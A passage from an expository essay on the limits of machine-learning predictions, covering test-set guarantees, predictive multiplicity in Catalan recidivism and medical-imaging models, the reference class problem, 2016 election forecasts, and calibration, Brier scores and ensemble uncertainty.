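Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model. The model is a set of candidate rules, or a set of probabilities for those rules, that expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. Nobody can prove that the algorithm will do well whatever the world is like, but one can prove that it makes good use of the data if the assumptions are right. For instance, a hospital might assume that some simple combination of age, diagnosis and previous admissions predicts well which patients will return.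 Learning theory then gives the hospital a reason to choose the combination with the fewest errors on past patients over the one with the most.

The hospital still has to defend its assumption that readmission depends mainly on these facts, but this is much narrower than assuming that nature is uniform, and doctors can gather evidence for or against it. That evidence will rest on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the demand for justification can go on forever. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* adds that a formal procedure for checking assumptions wouldn't end the regress, since somebody has to specify what it checks and what counts as passing. The hospital therefore can't completely prove that its model will work, but it can have better evidence for one assumption than for another.

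The reply works best when somebody has written down the assumptions. With large neural networks, much of the bias comes from the design and the training procedure. Researchers often call it a preference for simplicity, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that it is a substantive assumption about which models are good, although the label makes it sound like a general rule of good method.

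### What a test can guarantee

A hospital can check a model's accuracy without knowing any of the model's assumptions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a score on 1,000 test cases has at most about a 1.3% chance of being five or more percentage points off the model's true accuracy. This holds for any model, provided that nobody used the test cases to choose it and that future cases come from the same distribution.

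To see why the first condition matters, suppose the hospital tests 100 models on those 1,000 cases and keeps the best. Each model has at most a 1.3% chance of a misleading score. Adding these chances gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one score is misleading, but the total is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. With 2,000 cases, the limit falls to about 0.009% for each model and about 0.9% for all 100 together. More data can therefore let the hospital choose among more models, as long as it fixes its list of candidates in advance.

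Grote and colleagues describe a more general guarantee of the same kind for models chosen by their fit to the training data. It depends on the *capacity* of the set of candidate models, which is roughly how much the best-fitting model shifts when the data change slightly. Deep neural networks have so much capacity that the guarantee is useless for them. A network trained on pure noise will fit it closely and then fail on new cases, so developers of these networks depend heavily on an unused test set.

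**Reused test data.** *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes adjusting a model's settings on the test data as common practice. The best-known case of reuse is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers compared image classifiers for years. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested the classifiers on newly collected photographs, and accuracy dropped appreciably.

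But reuse was probably not the main cause. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that the classifiers kept almost the same ranking on the new photographs, and that rankings in Kaggle competitions also held up on hidden data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) points out that improvements on the old test largely carried over to the new one, which would not happen if researchers had mostly been fitting the old test's quirks. One likely reason is that classifiers built for the same benchmark make similar predictions, which leaves less room to exploit chance features of the test.

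This is reassuring about ordinary use but not about deliberate exploitation. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks produced false winners, which came first on the test set but not on held-out data. The problem was worse when the leaderboard gave more detailed feedback on several criteria.

**Distribution shift.** The second condition can fail suddenly. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and many American hospitals use a model that alerts staff to patients who may have it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Patient numbers fell by 35% but daily alerts rose by 43%, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

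These figures show that the model's behaviour changed, but not how many alerts were wrong. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because patients in hospital at that time were probably sicker than usual. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measures the errors directly, for a slower shift. It takes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applies it to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period.

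A model can also engage in shortcut learning, where it learns a pattern that predicts well in its training data but has little to do with what it is supposed to detect. Grote and colleagues give the example of models that classify disease from annotations in the margins of medical images. If doctors at one hospital mark suspicious scans, the marks predict disease in both the training and test images from that hospital. The test score is then accurate for that hospital, but the model fails when another hospital uses it on unmarked scans.

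A model that relies on the marks and a model that relies on the tissue can give the same output for every training image, just as "green" and "grue" both fit every emerald seen so far. In less clear cases, it is often hard to tell which patterns will hold elsewhere, because people rarely know enough about the causes. Grote and colleagues describe the remedy as largely trial and error, with expert knowledge and tests on data from other places.

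### Equally accurate models

Two models can disagree in this way even if neither has learned a shortcut. Suppose two readmission models each mislabel 130 of the thousand patients. If they mislabel the same 130, they agree on every patient. If their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree about 260. Both models are 87% accurate in either case, so their accuracy doesn't show how often they disagree.

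*Predictive multiplicity* occurs when equally accurate models give different predictions for the same case. In practice, researchers allow a small tolerance, ε, and study every model whose error is at most L* + ε, where L* is the error of the best available model. They call these models the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

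Small choices in training can make models disagree a lot. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that models differing only in random aspects of training, such as the order of the cases, gave conflicting labels for up to about half the cases. A larger Rashomon set did not always mean more disagreement. Forecasts of quantities over time can also conflict. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 types of neural network on 11 datasets and found that models that performed almost equally well sometimes predicted changes in opposite directions.

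### Recidivism in Catalonia

Disagreement matters more when a prediction affects somebody's liberty. Prisons in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. It combines 43 facts about a prisoner into a risk level, which staff consider in their evaluations and judges may consider when deciding on parole.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, labelled 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 by whether the person returned to prison for a new crime within five years. They looked for simple scoring models that add up whole-number points. They required that improving on a risk factor never raise a prisoner's score, and favoured models whose error rates differed little by age, sex and nationality. They found 78 models of similar quality.

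They also worked out how badly such a group could disagree. Suppose r of K models are wrong about a prisoner. With only two possible labels, the wrong models all agree with each other, and so do the right ones, which leaves r(K − r) pairs that disagree. Agreement over all prisoners is lowest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible. If the models' average error rate is L, write μ for KL, the average number of models that are wrong about each person, and δ for the fractional part of μ. The average share of pairs that agree is then at least

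1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

For the two hospital models, K is 2 and L is 0.13, so the formula gives 0.74. This matches the worst case above, in which they disagree on 260 of every 1,000 patients. For 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, which is close to the error rate of Singh and Castillo's basic scoring models, the formula gives about 0.54. Models that assigned labels by tossing coins would agree almost as often, half the time, so this guarantee is of little use.

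The actual agreement was much higher. For the 1,881 people released in 2019, whom Singh and Castillo had set aside for testing, two models picked at random from the 78 agreed 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people, and they disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off. The models agreed this often even though they gave quite different weights to the same facts.

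Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped by ruling out models that would have disagreed more. But the fairness requirement is a doubtful explanation. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites a finding by Long and colleagues that making error rates more equal between groups can make predictions more arbitrary for individuals.

### Giving prisoners the lowest score

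When the models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score any of the 78 models gives. A prisoner then counts as likely to reoffend only if every model agrees. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. They also point out that prisoners usually can't see the scoring rule, so they can't discover that an equally good model would have treated them better.

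The following counts are approximate and come from the error rates in the study. About 545 of the 1,881 people returned to prison.

| Method | Wrongly labelled likely to return | Returned but missed |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 70 | 460 |
| One basic scoring model (average of ten) | 570 | 90 |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 370 | 170 |

Compared with a single basic model, the policy wrongly labels about 200 fewer people high-risk but misses about 80 more who return. It also had the best balanced accuracy of the methods Singh and Castillo tried for settling disagreements. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates of correct prediction for people who returned and people who didn't.

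Part of this success may come from offsetting skewed training data rather than from the models' disagreement. Confirming that someone has stayed out of prison for five years takes five years, so the training data included recent returners but not recent non-returners. About 55% of the training cases had returned to prison, compared with 29% of the test cases. Models trained on such data may well overstate risk, and always taking the lowest score would partly correct for that. A single model with a stricter cut-off might have achieved some of the same improvement.

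The policy also shifts the arbitrariness to the choice of how many models to look for, since adding another acceptable model to the group can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it. Still, if someone has to bear the consequences of an unsettled question, there is a good case that it should be the institution rather than the prisoner.

### Medical models that differ by a random seed

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues seem to reach a much more worrying result in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). They trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, including X-rays and blood cells, with 50 models for each combination of dataset and network design. Those 50 differed only in the random starting values of the final layer. The models disagreed about 1.2% of blood-cell images with one design and 50% of breast ultrasounds with another.

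The contrast with RisCanvi is smaller than it looks. The 50% counts every image on which at least one of the 50 models differs from the others, while the 91% is for pairs of models. Counted the first way, the RisCanvi models disagreed about roughly 30% of people, which is well within the medical range. That figure could rise if researchers found additional acceptable models.

The medical models may also be less equal than the title suggests. The test set had only 156 ultrasound images, so the main statistical comparison could not distinguish a model with a 7% error rate from one with nearly 18%. A second comparison, of whether models erred on the same images, found more differences. For abdominal scans with one network design, only 12% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best on the test set. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from worse models. But a hospital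 can't simply choose the top-scoring model, because picking the best of 50 on the test data violates the first condition of the guarantee. Lockfisch and colleagues also found that scores on one set of held-out images were a poor guide to scores on another.

Accuracy seems to explain much of the range in how often models disagreed. The blood-cell models were right about 99% of the time and had nearly 12,000 training images, while the ultrasound models were right less than 90% of the time and had 546. Larger networks also disagreed less where they were clearly more accurate.

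### How far the predictions are arbitrary

Lockfisch and colleagues argue that relying on one model exposes some patients to arbitrary diagnoses, because a different random seed would have given a different answer. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes ways to make equally accurate models agree, and borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" from earlier work. If one model refuses somebody a loan and an equally accurate one would have approved it, the lender has trouble explaining why the first model's decision should count.

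The charge is fair only for the people on whom good models disagree. If all 78 models give a prisoner the same label, the prison's choice of model didn't affect that label. Even where labels differ, the models' scores may be close, since 49% and 51% fall on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off. Choosing one label is then arbitrary, and the institution could avoid doing so by admitting that the case is close.

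Institutions can also find out which cases are affected. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) finds that a small but varied group of models can estimate well how much models conflict. In one test, the small group's estimate nearly matched that of a set of about two million models. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest making a prediction only when all the models in a small group agree and sending other cases to a doctor. This generally made the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable, but some patients received no prediction.

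However, agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, warn that models can agree and all be wrong, as happened with some of Lockfisch and colleagues' X-rays. The Catalan figures suggest this can be common. If two models are each wrong about 35% of people and disagree about only 9%, they must both be wrong about roughly 30%. The second model would contradict only about one in eight of the first one's mistakes. The mistakes they share may come from irreducible error or from flaws common to both models, and comparing the models can't show which.

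## What a probability means for a single case

A forecaster who gave Hillary Clinton an 80% chance of winning the 2016 election also gave Donald Trump a 20% chance, so Trump's victory did not contradict the forecast. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach suggest reading the 80% to mean that Clinton would win about four out of five elections like this one, if the forecaster's assumptions are correct. But the election happened only once, so it isn't obvious what would make the figure right or wrong, or even what it describes.

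### The forecasts of 2016

BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) compared the best-known forecasts after the vote. Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight had given Trump a 29% chance of winning, PredictWise 11%, Daily Kos 8% and the Huffington Post 1.7%. Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium had given Clinton a 99% chance.

These forecasters mostly used the same polls and expected Clinton to win nearly the same states. The forecasting site Votamatic (2016) explains that FiveThirtyEight gave a forecast closer to 50% because it trusted the polls less than the others did, not because it thought they looked better for Trump.

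Two days before the 2016 US presidential election, Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, showed that Clinton's probability of winning depended heavily on his estimate of how far the polls as a whole might be off. The state polls would all have had to shift by 2.6 percentage points against her to make the election a toss-up. Assuming a typical error of less than one point gave her a 98–99% chance, and an error of 1.1 points gave 95%. An error of five points gave about the same uncertainty as FiveThirtyEight's forecast, but Wang could find no precedent for polls missing by that much against a front-runner. On election day, Wang (2016), in *Final Projections 2016*, used 1.1 points and a slightly smaller lead, and arrived at 93%. He later admitted that his estimate of the polls' shared error had been too low by a factor of five.

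Trump's victory was strong evidence against the forecasts that were most confident Clinton would win. If one forecaster gave him a 29% chance and another gave him 1%, his win favours the first by 29 to 1. But it hardly separates a forecaster who gave him 29% from one who gave him 20%, since it favours the first by only 29 to 20.

The state results look like fifty more tests, but they are worth far fewer. Wang called 46 states correctly, more than anyone else whom BuzzFeed News examined, although his national forecast was among the most overconfident. The polls had erred in the same direction in most states, so a forecaster who was wrong about one close state was likely to be wrong about others. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, put this into a formula. Suppose a forecaster predicts N contests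 in each of T elections, that her success in each contest has variance σ², and that her successes in any two contests of the same year have correlation ρ. The variance of her measured accuracy is then

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Adding contests shrinks only the first term. With a correlation of 0.3, 51 contests in one year provide about as much information as three independent ones.

Grimmer and colleagues also calculate that a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of beating the record of someone tossing a coin. Distinguishing a forecaster with 89% accuracy from one with 85% would take 2,588 years.

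The statistician Andrew Gelman replies in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2024) that the comparison with a coin counts only who won. Forecasters also predict the margin, so we can tell much sooner that a model is good if it gets margins right to within a few points. But he accepts that, although election results can rule out forecasts such as 99% for Clinton, they can't show which reasonable forecast is best.

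### One patient, several rates

Even a forecaster with thousands of years of results would have to decide which elections were "like this one". Hospitals have many more cases to learn from, but they face the same choice. Take a woman of 78 who lives alone and is going home after a planned hip replacement. Suppose the hospital's records show these rates of return within 30 days:

| Group | Patients on record | Returned | Rate |
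|---|---|---|---|
| Aged over 75 | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |
| Planned hip replacement | 1,500 | 90 | 6% |
| Living alone | 1,200 | 240 | 20% |
| All three | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |

Every rate is correct for its group, and she belongs to all four groups. The *reference class problem* is that nothing in the records makes one of them the right group for her. The last group is based on the most information about her, but it has only eight patients, so one more return would have made its rate 25%, and one fewer would have made it zero.

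Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces the problem to the logician John Venn, who described it in 1866, and argues that doctors have largely overlooked it. Stern's main evidence is a study by Lemeshow and colleagues, who applied two models that predict death in intensive care to the same 11,320 patients. The models were about equally well calibrated and equally good at separating patients who died from those who survived. Their average predictions differed by only one percentage point, but their predictions for individual patients differed by more than 20 points in 19.8% of cases and by between 10 and 20 points in another 19.1%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, and only three were in both.

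Stern also gives a toy example in which three of six patients will die. A test puts three patients in a high-risk group, where two die, and three in a low-risk group, where one dies. Nine different tests could do this, because the high-risk group can contain any two of the patients who die and any one of the survivors. All nine are equally accurate, but no patient is in the same group in every test.

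Stern concludes that people have no unique risk, only a probability given a particular set of risk factors. The toy example doesn't quite support this. Each patient who dies is in the high-risk group in six of the nine tests, and each survivor in only three, so a doctor who saw all nine results could tell exactly who would die. Valid models may disagree because each lacks information that the other includes.

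### Dawid's two routes

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2018) surveys the ways of defining one person's risk. He distinguishes two approaches, one that starts from group frequencies and tries to work out the individual's risk from them, and another that starts from individual probabilities and compares them with group frequencies.

The simplest way to assign a probability to an individual is to use the group's frequency. Someone who takes probability to mean long-run frequency can do this only if the group's members are identical in all relevant respects, which is plausible for tosses of one coin but not for hip patients.

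Someone who takes probability to mean the odds at which she would bet needs a weaker condition, *exchangeability*. Cases are exchangeable for her if she has no information to tell them apart, so their order makes no difference to her. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that she must then expect the frequency to settle at some limit, and that if she learned this limit, she should adopt it as her probability for each case. A teacher who knows nothing about her individual students can therefore use the overall failure rate for each of them. But if she learns that one student, Karl, is particularly bright, that rate is no longer right for him.

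Suppose the teacher has only exam records, and Karl is about to take a statistics exam. The teacher could estimate his risk of failing from his failure rate in other subjects, or from other students' failure rate in statistics. Each estimate follows from a reasonable judgement of exchangeability, but the two rates will usually differ, and combining them takes advanced mathematics.

Karl's failure rate over endless attempts at the same exam isn't his risk on the first attempt if each failure lowers his confidence, each pass raises it, and this affects his later results. Dawid compares this to an urn that starts with one red ball and one green ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The probability of red on the first draw is one half, but the long-run share of red draws can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending largely on the early draws.

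Dawid finds little evidence that the rate would settle at some "deep" risk as a hospital added more facts about a patient. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because the group of matching patients shrinks to one person. With enough detail, the rate might also just be 0 or 1.

On the reverse route, forecasters may state any probabilities they like, and others check them against what happens. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is right on average, but she fails a check on the odd-numbered days alone. The strictest version checks every subset of cases that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information. Dawid proved in 1982 that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass all such checks over an infinite sequence of cases, the difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero.

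This theorem comes close to determining individual probabilities from group data, but it doesn't determine the hip patient's risk. The checks concern infinite sequences, so a forecaster could change the figure for her, or for any finite number of patients, and still pass. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass. The probabilities also depend on the information used.

Dawid would still assign risks to individuals. If asked about a prisoner's risk of violence, he would consider everything he knew about the man, state the odds at which he would bet, and let others judge him by his record over many such forecasts. He believes the prisoner has no objective risk against which to judge the forecast.

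### Making two models agree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, agree that nobody can learn an individual's probability from data. But they prove that two people who accept the same data can bring their models close together, improving them on the way. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. List everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than a chosen margin, ε. If these people make up less than a chosen share of the population, α, stop.
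2. Divide them into a group for whom model A's prediction is higher and a group for whom model B's is higher.
3. In each group, find the gap between each model's average prediction and the observed rate. Multiply the square of the gap by the group's share of the population, and choose the model and group with the largest result.
4. Shift that model's predictions for the whole group by the gap, so that their average matches the observed rate. Return to step 1.

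Suppose two readmission models make predictions for 1,000 new patients, with ε set at 10 percentage points and α at 5%. They disagree about 200 patients:

| Group | Model A | Model B | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 patients, A higher | 40% each | 20% each | 36 (24%) |
| 50 patients, B higher | 10% each | 30% each | 14 (28%) |

The largest result in step 3 is 0.15 × 0.16² = 0.00384, for model A on the 150 patients. The next largest is 0.00162, for model A on the other 50. So the algorithm lowers model A's prediction for the 150 from 40% to 24%. The models now differ by only four points for those patients, which counts as agreement. The other 50 patients are still 5% of the total, so a second round raises model A's prediction for them from 10% to 28%. The algorithm then stops.

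It always has to stop, because each correction makes a model more accurate. Shifting the predictions lowers the model's average squared error by exactly the amount calculated in step 3. This amount can't be tiny. If the models disagree about at least a share α of the population, one of the two groups must contain at least α/2. The models' average predictions in that group differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is more than ε/2 from the observed rate. The best correction therefore removes at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. Since squared error can't fall below zero, the number of corrections is limited. (The published algorithm also rounds each correction, which can halve the minimum improvement.)

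The same reasoning applies to the intensive-care models. They differed by more than 20 points for about 2,240 patients, so one of them must have been wrong by more than 10 points on average for some group of at least 1,120 of those patients. Lemeshow and colleagues' data could therefore have improved at least one of the models.

On this view, equally accurate models continue to disagree widely because researchers consider only models of a certain type. The corrected model may be of a different type, so a prison that wants a short scoring rule may reject it.

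The algorithm also needs data that neither party used in training. Roth and colleagues call the amount required remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. But it grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), which is 800,000 for the values in the example, before allowing for constants and logarithms. Far fewer cases will reveal large errors like model A's, but a single hospital may not have enough for the full guarantee.

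### What agreement does not prove

Two models can agree and still make the same mistakes, as the Catalan ones seem to have. If both give a 20% risk to all 300 patients in the hospital's middle group, the algorithm will correct nothing, even though a third model that accounted for who lives alone would show that both could be improved.

Roth and colleagues give an example in which records of outcomes could never show the probability of rain on a given day. Suppose people record only each day's date and whether it rained. Every day might have a 50% chance of rain. Or God might have chosen half of all days at random before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The records would look the same in both cases, because each date occurs only once.

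If two models agree about 99% of people, that is also little comfort to the other 1%, who get conflicting predictions. Roth and colleagues reply that this group is small enough for an institution to treat differently, for instance by sending their cases to a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction is more favourable to them.

### Whether there is a true probability to find

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that people construct probabilities rather than discover them. Every probability comes from an abstraction, which keeps some facts and ignores the rest, and a predictor, which turns the abstraction into a number. A hospital can treat the hip patient as "over 75" and look up a probability of 25%, or as "planned hip replacement" and look up 6%. Even casino odds depend on an abstraction. A gambler who gives every roulette number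 the same probability ignores how the wheel and ball are moving. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results better, and used it successfully in casinos.

Höltgen therefore denies that the reference class problem is a problem. People can use calibrated predictions to work out how many events in a set will happen, but not which ones, so they should choose a method that is likely to be calibrated on the sets they care about. A manager planning beds for elderly patients needs the predictions for over-75s to add up to the right number of returns, while a surgeon planning follow-up calls after hip replacements needs the right total for hip replacement patients.

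This is a good answer for the manager and the surgeon, but the patient cares about only one case. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too strong an assumption for a handful of grave decisions, and suggests more caution there. A method's good record still gives the patient some reason to take its prediction seriously.

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87% because she carried a faulty gene. Dawid thinks the figure came from a genetics company's website, which gave women with such mutations a risk of "up to 87%", and he asks whether she was right to treat it as her own. Höltgen answers that she was, but that the risk depended on a model. But "up to" makes 87% the top of a range, so on Höltgen's own terms it may have been a poor prediction for her.

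Other philosophers hold that a single case can have a true chance, whether or not anyone can find it. Karl Popper saw probability as a *propensity*, a physical tendency to produce an outcome, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill. David Lewis's Principal Principle connects chance to belief. Roughly, if you learn that an event has a 60% chance, and nothing else relevant, you should be 60% confident that it will happen. On this view, Clinton may have had a definite chance of winning on the eve of the election, which the forecasters were trying to estimate.

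The idea suits radioactive decay but is harder to apply to elections and patients. Dawid points out that the Principal Principle gives no way to calculate a chance, and that in practice people can estimate propensities only from frequencies. Lewis also thought objective chances can't exist in a deterministic world. Höltgen adds that even if quantum events give a coin toss a true chance, nobody could work it out, and it might differ greatly from the predictions people find useful.

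These arguments show that a hospital would have little use for true chances, but not that true chances don't exist. Höltgen therefore goes too far in concluding that there are "no true probabilities to uncover", especially since the paper leaves open whether the world is deterministic.

Even if all probabilities are constructed, some are better than others. Wang's 99% and FiveThirtyEight's 71% both depended on judgements about polling error. Anyone could question those judgements by looking at past polls, without knowing Clinton's true chance. A forecast of 80% can be assessed in the same way, by how the forecaster arrived at it and how well the same method has done elsewhere. Trump's victory adds only a little to that evidence.

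## How uncertainty is reported and how a report is checked

The outcomes of a thousand patients can be good evidence about a model, whereas the result of one election is only weak evidence about a forecaster. A hospital can check its readmission scores by waiting 30 days and comparing them with which patients were readmitted. There are several ways to make this comparison, and the same scores may do well on one and badly on another.

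### Calibration error

The usual measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the observed frequencies is the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, the hospital sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the patients:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed rate in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

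Here n_b is the number of patients in bin b and N is the total. Haußmann and colleagues give the version for classifiers, which compares a model's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label is right.

Three models predict the chance of return for the thousand patients, who fall into groups of 600, 300 and 100 with true return rates of 5%, 20% and 60%. The original model gives each group its true rate. A constant model gives everyone 15%, the overall rate. An overconfident model gives the groups 1%, 5% and 95%.

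| Model | Calibration error | Brier score | Correct labels with a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.1005 | 87% |
| Constant | 0 | 0.1275 | 85% |
| Overconfident | 0.104 | 0.1205 | 87% |

With one bin for each group, the overconfident model's gaps are 4, 15 and 35 percentage points. Its calibration error is therefore 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.35, or 0.104.

The constant model has no calibration error, since 15% of the patients do return, but it doesn't help in deciding whom to phone because it gives every patient the same risk. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative, since a forecaster who knows the average can always be calibrated by predicting it for everyone.

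Calibration error also depends on how patients are divided into bins. If the hospital put all thousand patients in a single bin, the overconfident model's average prediction would be 11.6% against an observed 15%, and its calibration error would drop to 0.034. Errors within a bin can also cancel out. The original model has a calibration error of zero, yet it gives 20% to all 300 patients in the middle group, where half of those who live alone return and only 5% of the others do. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* cites earlier findings that a single overall figure often hides such differences between groups.

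### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a different measure in 1950. Write p for the probability given to a patient, and let y be 1 if the patient returns and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A patient with a 20% score adds 0.64 to the sum by returning and 0.04 by staying away. Lower scores are better. This is the squared error of the earlier decomposition, so the original model's 0.1005 is the irreducible error for the three recorded groups. (Haußmann and colleagues also give a version that adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question, that version doubles the figure, so it is worth checking which one a developer has used.)

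The other two models score worse than the original for different reasons. The overconfident model's probabilities are wrong, and the squares of its three gaps, weighted by group size, add 0.0200 to the original model's score. The constant model's single probability is right on average, but its score is 0.0270 worse than the original's because it doesn't separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

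The overconfident model therefore has the better Brier score, even though only the constant model is calibrated. It is also much easier to repair. Once the hospital has seen enough outcomes, it can replace every 95% with 60%, every 5% with 20% and every 1% with 5%, which turns the overconfident model into the original one. The same repair can't improve the constant model, which has only one number to replace. This is a simple example of why calibration alone can't fix errors in ranking, a point Rabanser (2025) makes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* about models that decline to answer when their confidence is low.

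The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a patient's true risk is r and the forecaster gives p, the expected score is

r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

which is lowest when p equals r. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. Not every reasonable-looking measure is proper. Suppose a hospital judged its forecasters by the plain distance between p and y instead of the square. For a patient with a 20% risk, a forecast of 20% would miss by 0.32 on average, and a forecast of zero would miss by only 0.20. A developer paid by that measure would do best to round every risk down to zero or up to one, and the nurses would never learn which cases were doubtful.

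### The check has an error of its own

These figures assume that outcomes match the true rates exactly, which rarely happens. Of a hundred patients with a 60% risk, the number who return will typically differ from 60 by about four, by chance. If the hospital tested the original model on a thousand new patients, it should expect a measured calibration error of about 0.014, even though the true error is zero. With a hundred patients, it should expect about 0.04. A small calibration error on a small sample is therefore hard to interpret, and so is a small difference between two models.

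Because of this noise, correcting the scores can make them worse. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* tests three standard recalibration methods on nine sets of credit records, ranging from about a thousand borrowers to about 250,000, with a fifth of each set held out to fit the correction. Recalibration helped models whose probabilities were systematically wrong. But it could increase the calibration error of models that were already well calibrated, and make equally accurate models disagree about more borrowers. Methods that can fit almost any pattern in the held-out data did the most harm. The likely cause is that a flexible correction fitted to few cases picks up chance patterns in them.

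It also points out that somebody could exploit this. A lender could try several defensible corrections and keep the one that turns down a particular applicant, and the overall measures would barely change. Rabanser describes a more direct abuse, in which a developer makes a model report false uncertainty to deny people service while its accuracy stays high. A calibration audit can help, because a model that reports 60% confidence in answers that are right 95% of the time is badly calibrated too. But the audit has to include enough of the people the developer targeted.

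### Disagreement between models

A score such as 50% doesn't show whether the model has good evidence of an even chance or hardly any evidence. Developers often try to tell these cases apart with an *ensemble*. They train several models on the same task, usually from different random starting points, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

The usual measure of disagreement between models is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two models both give an event a 50% probability, the average prediction and both separate predictions have entropies of one bit, so the disagreement is zero. If one model gives 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of one bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits.

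Robin Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (June 2026) proves that the amount of disagreement between models can depend on how developers trained them rather than on how much anyone knows.

A trial that recruits only adults can't show what a treatment does for children. If the recovery rate for treated children is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, the best forecast for a child is a 50% chance of recovery. Learning which rate is correct would remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty about whether the child will recover. An ensemble would report this correctly if half its members predicted 90% and half predicted 10%.

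But suppose developers train each model on thousands of simulated trials, and the treatment works for children in half of them. Nothing in the adult data distinguishes the two kinds of trial, so forecasting 50% every time gives the smallest loss. As training improves, every model converges on that forecast and the disagreement vanishes, even though the uncertainty remains. In Young's experiment, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.3681 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), while the disagreement among eight small neural networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

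A calibration test won't reveal the problem. Across the simulated trials, half the children recover, so the 50% forecast is correct as a probability. But the ensemble doesn't show that treating a few children would greatly improve the forecast.

In other conditions, models can disagree too much. If no patient in the training data takes a certain new drug, the column for that drug contains only zeros. In a simple linear model, training then never changes the weight on that column, so each model keeps its random starting weight. The models will disagree about the first patient who takes the drug, but how much they disagree depends on how widely the programmer spread the starting weights. Doubling that spread quadruples the variance of the predictions, even though the evidence is the same.

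Young derives an exact formula for the variance within an ensemble of linear models that have more weights than training cases, and checks it on models with 60 weights and 20 cases. Across a roughly 300-fold range in the spread of the starting weights, the variance within ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. This variance matched the true uncertainty only where the starting spread happened to equal the spread of plausible true weights.

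Young places most working ensembles somewhere between these two extremes. Disagreement can still be useful despite the proofs. When Lockfisch and colleagues accepted only diagnoses on which a small group of models agreed, the accepted diagnoses were generally more accurate. Researchers have also found ways to choose the random starting points so that disagreement reflects uncertainty, at least in simple models. But the size of the disagreement has no fixed meaning without such precautions, and agreement is poor evidence that the models' answer is correct.

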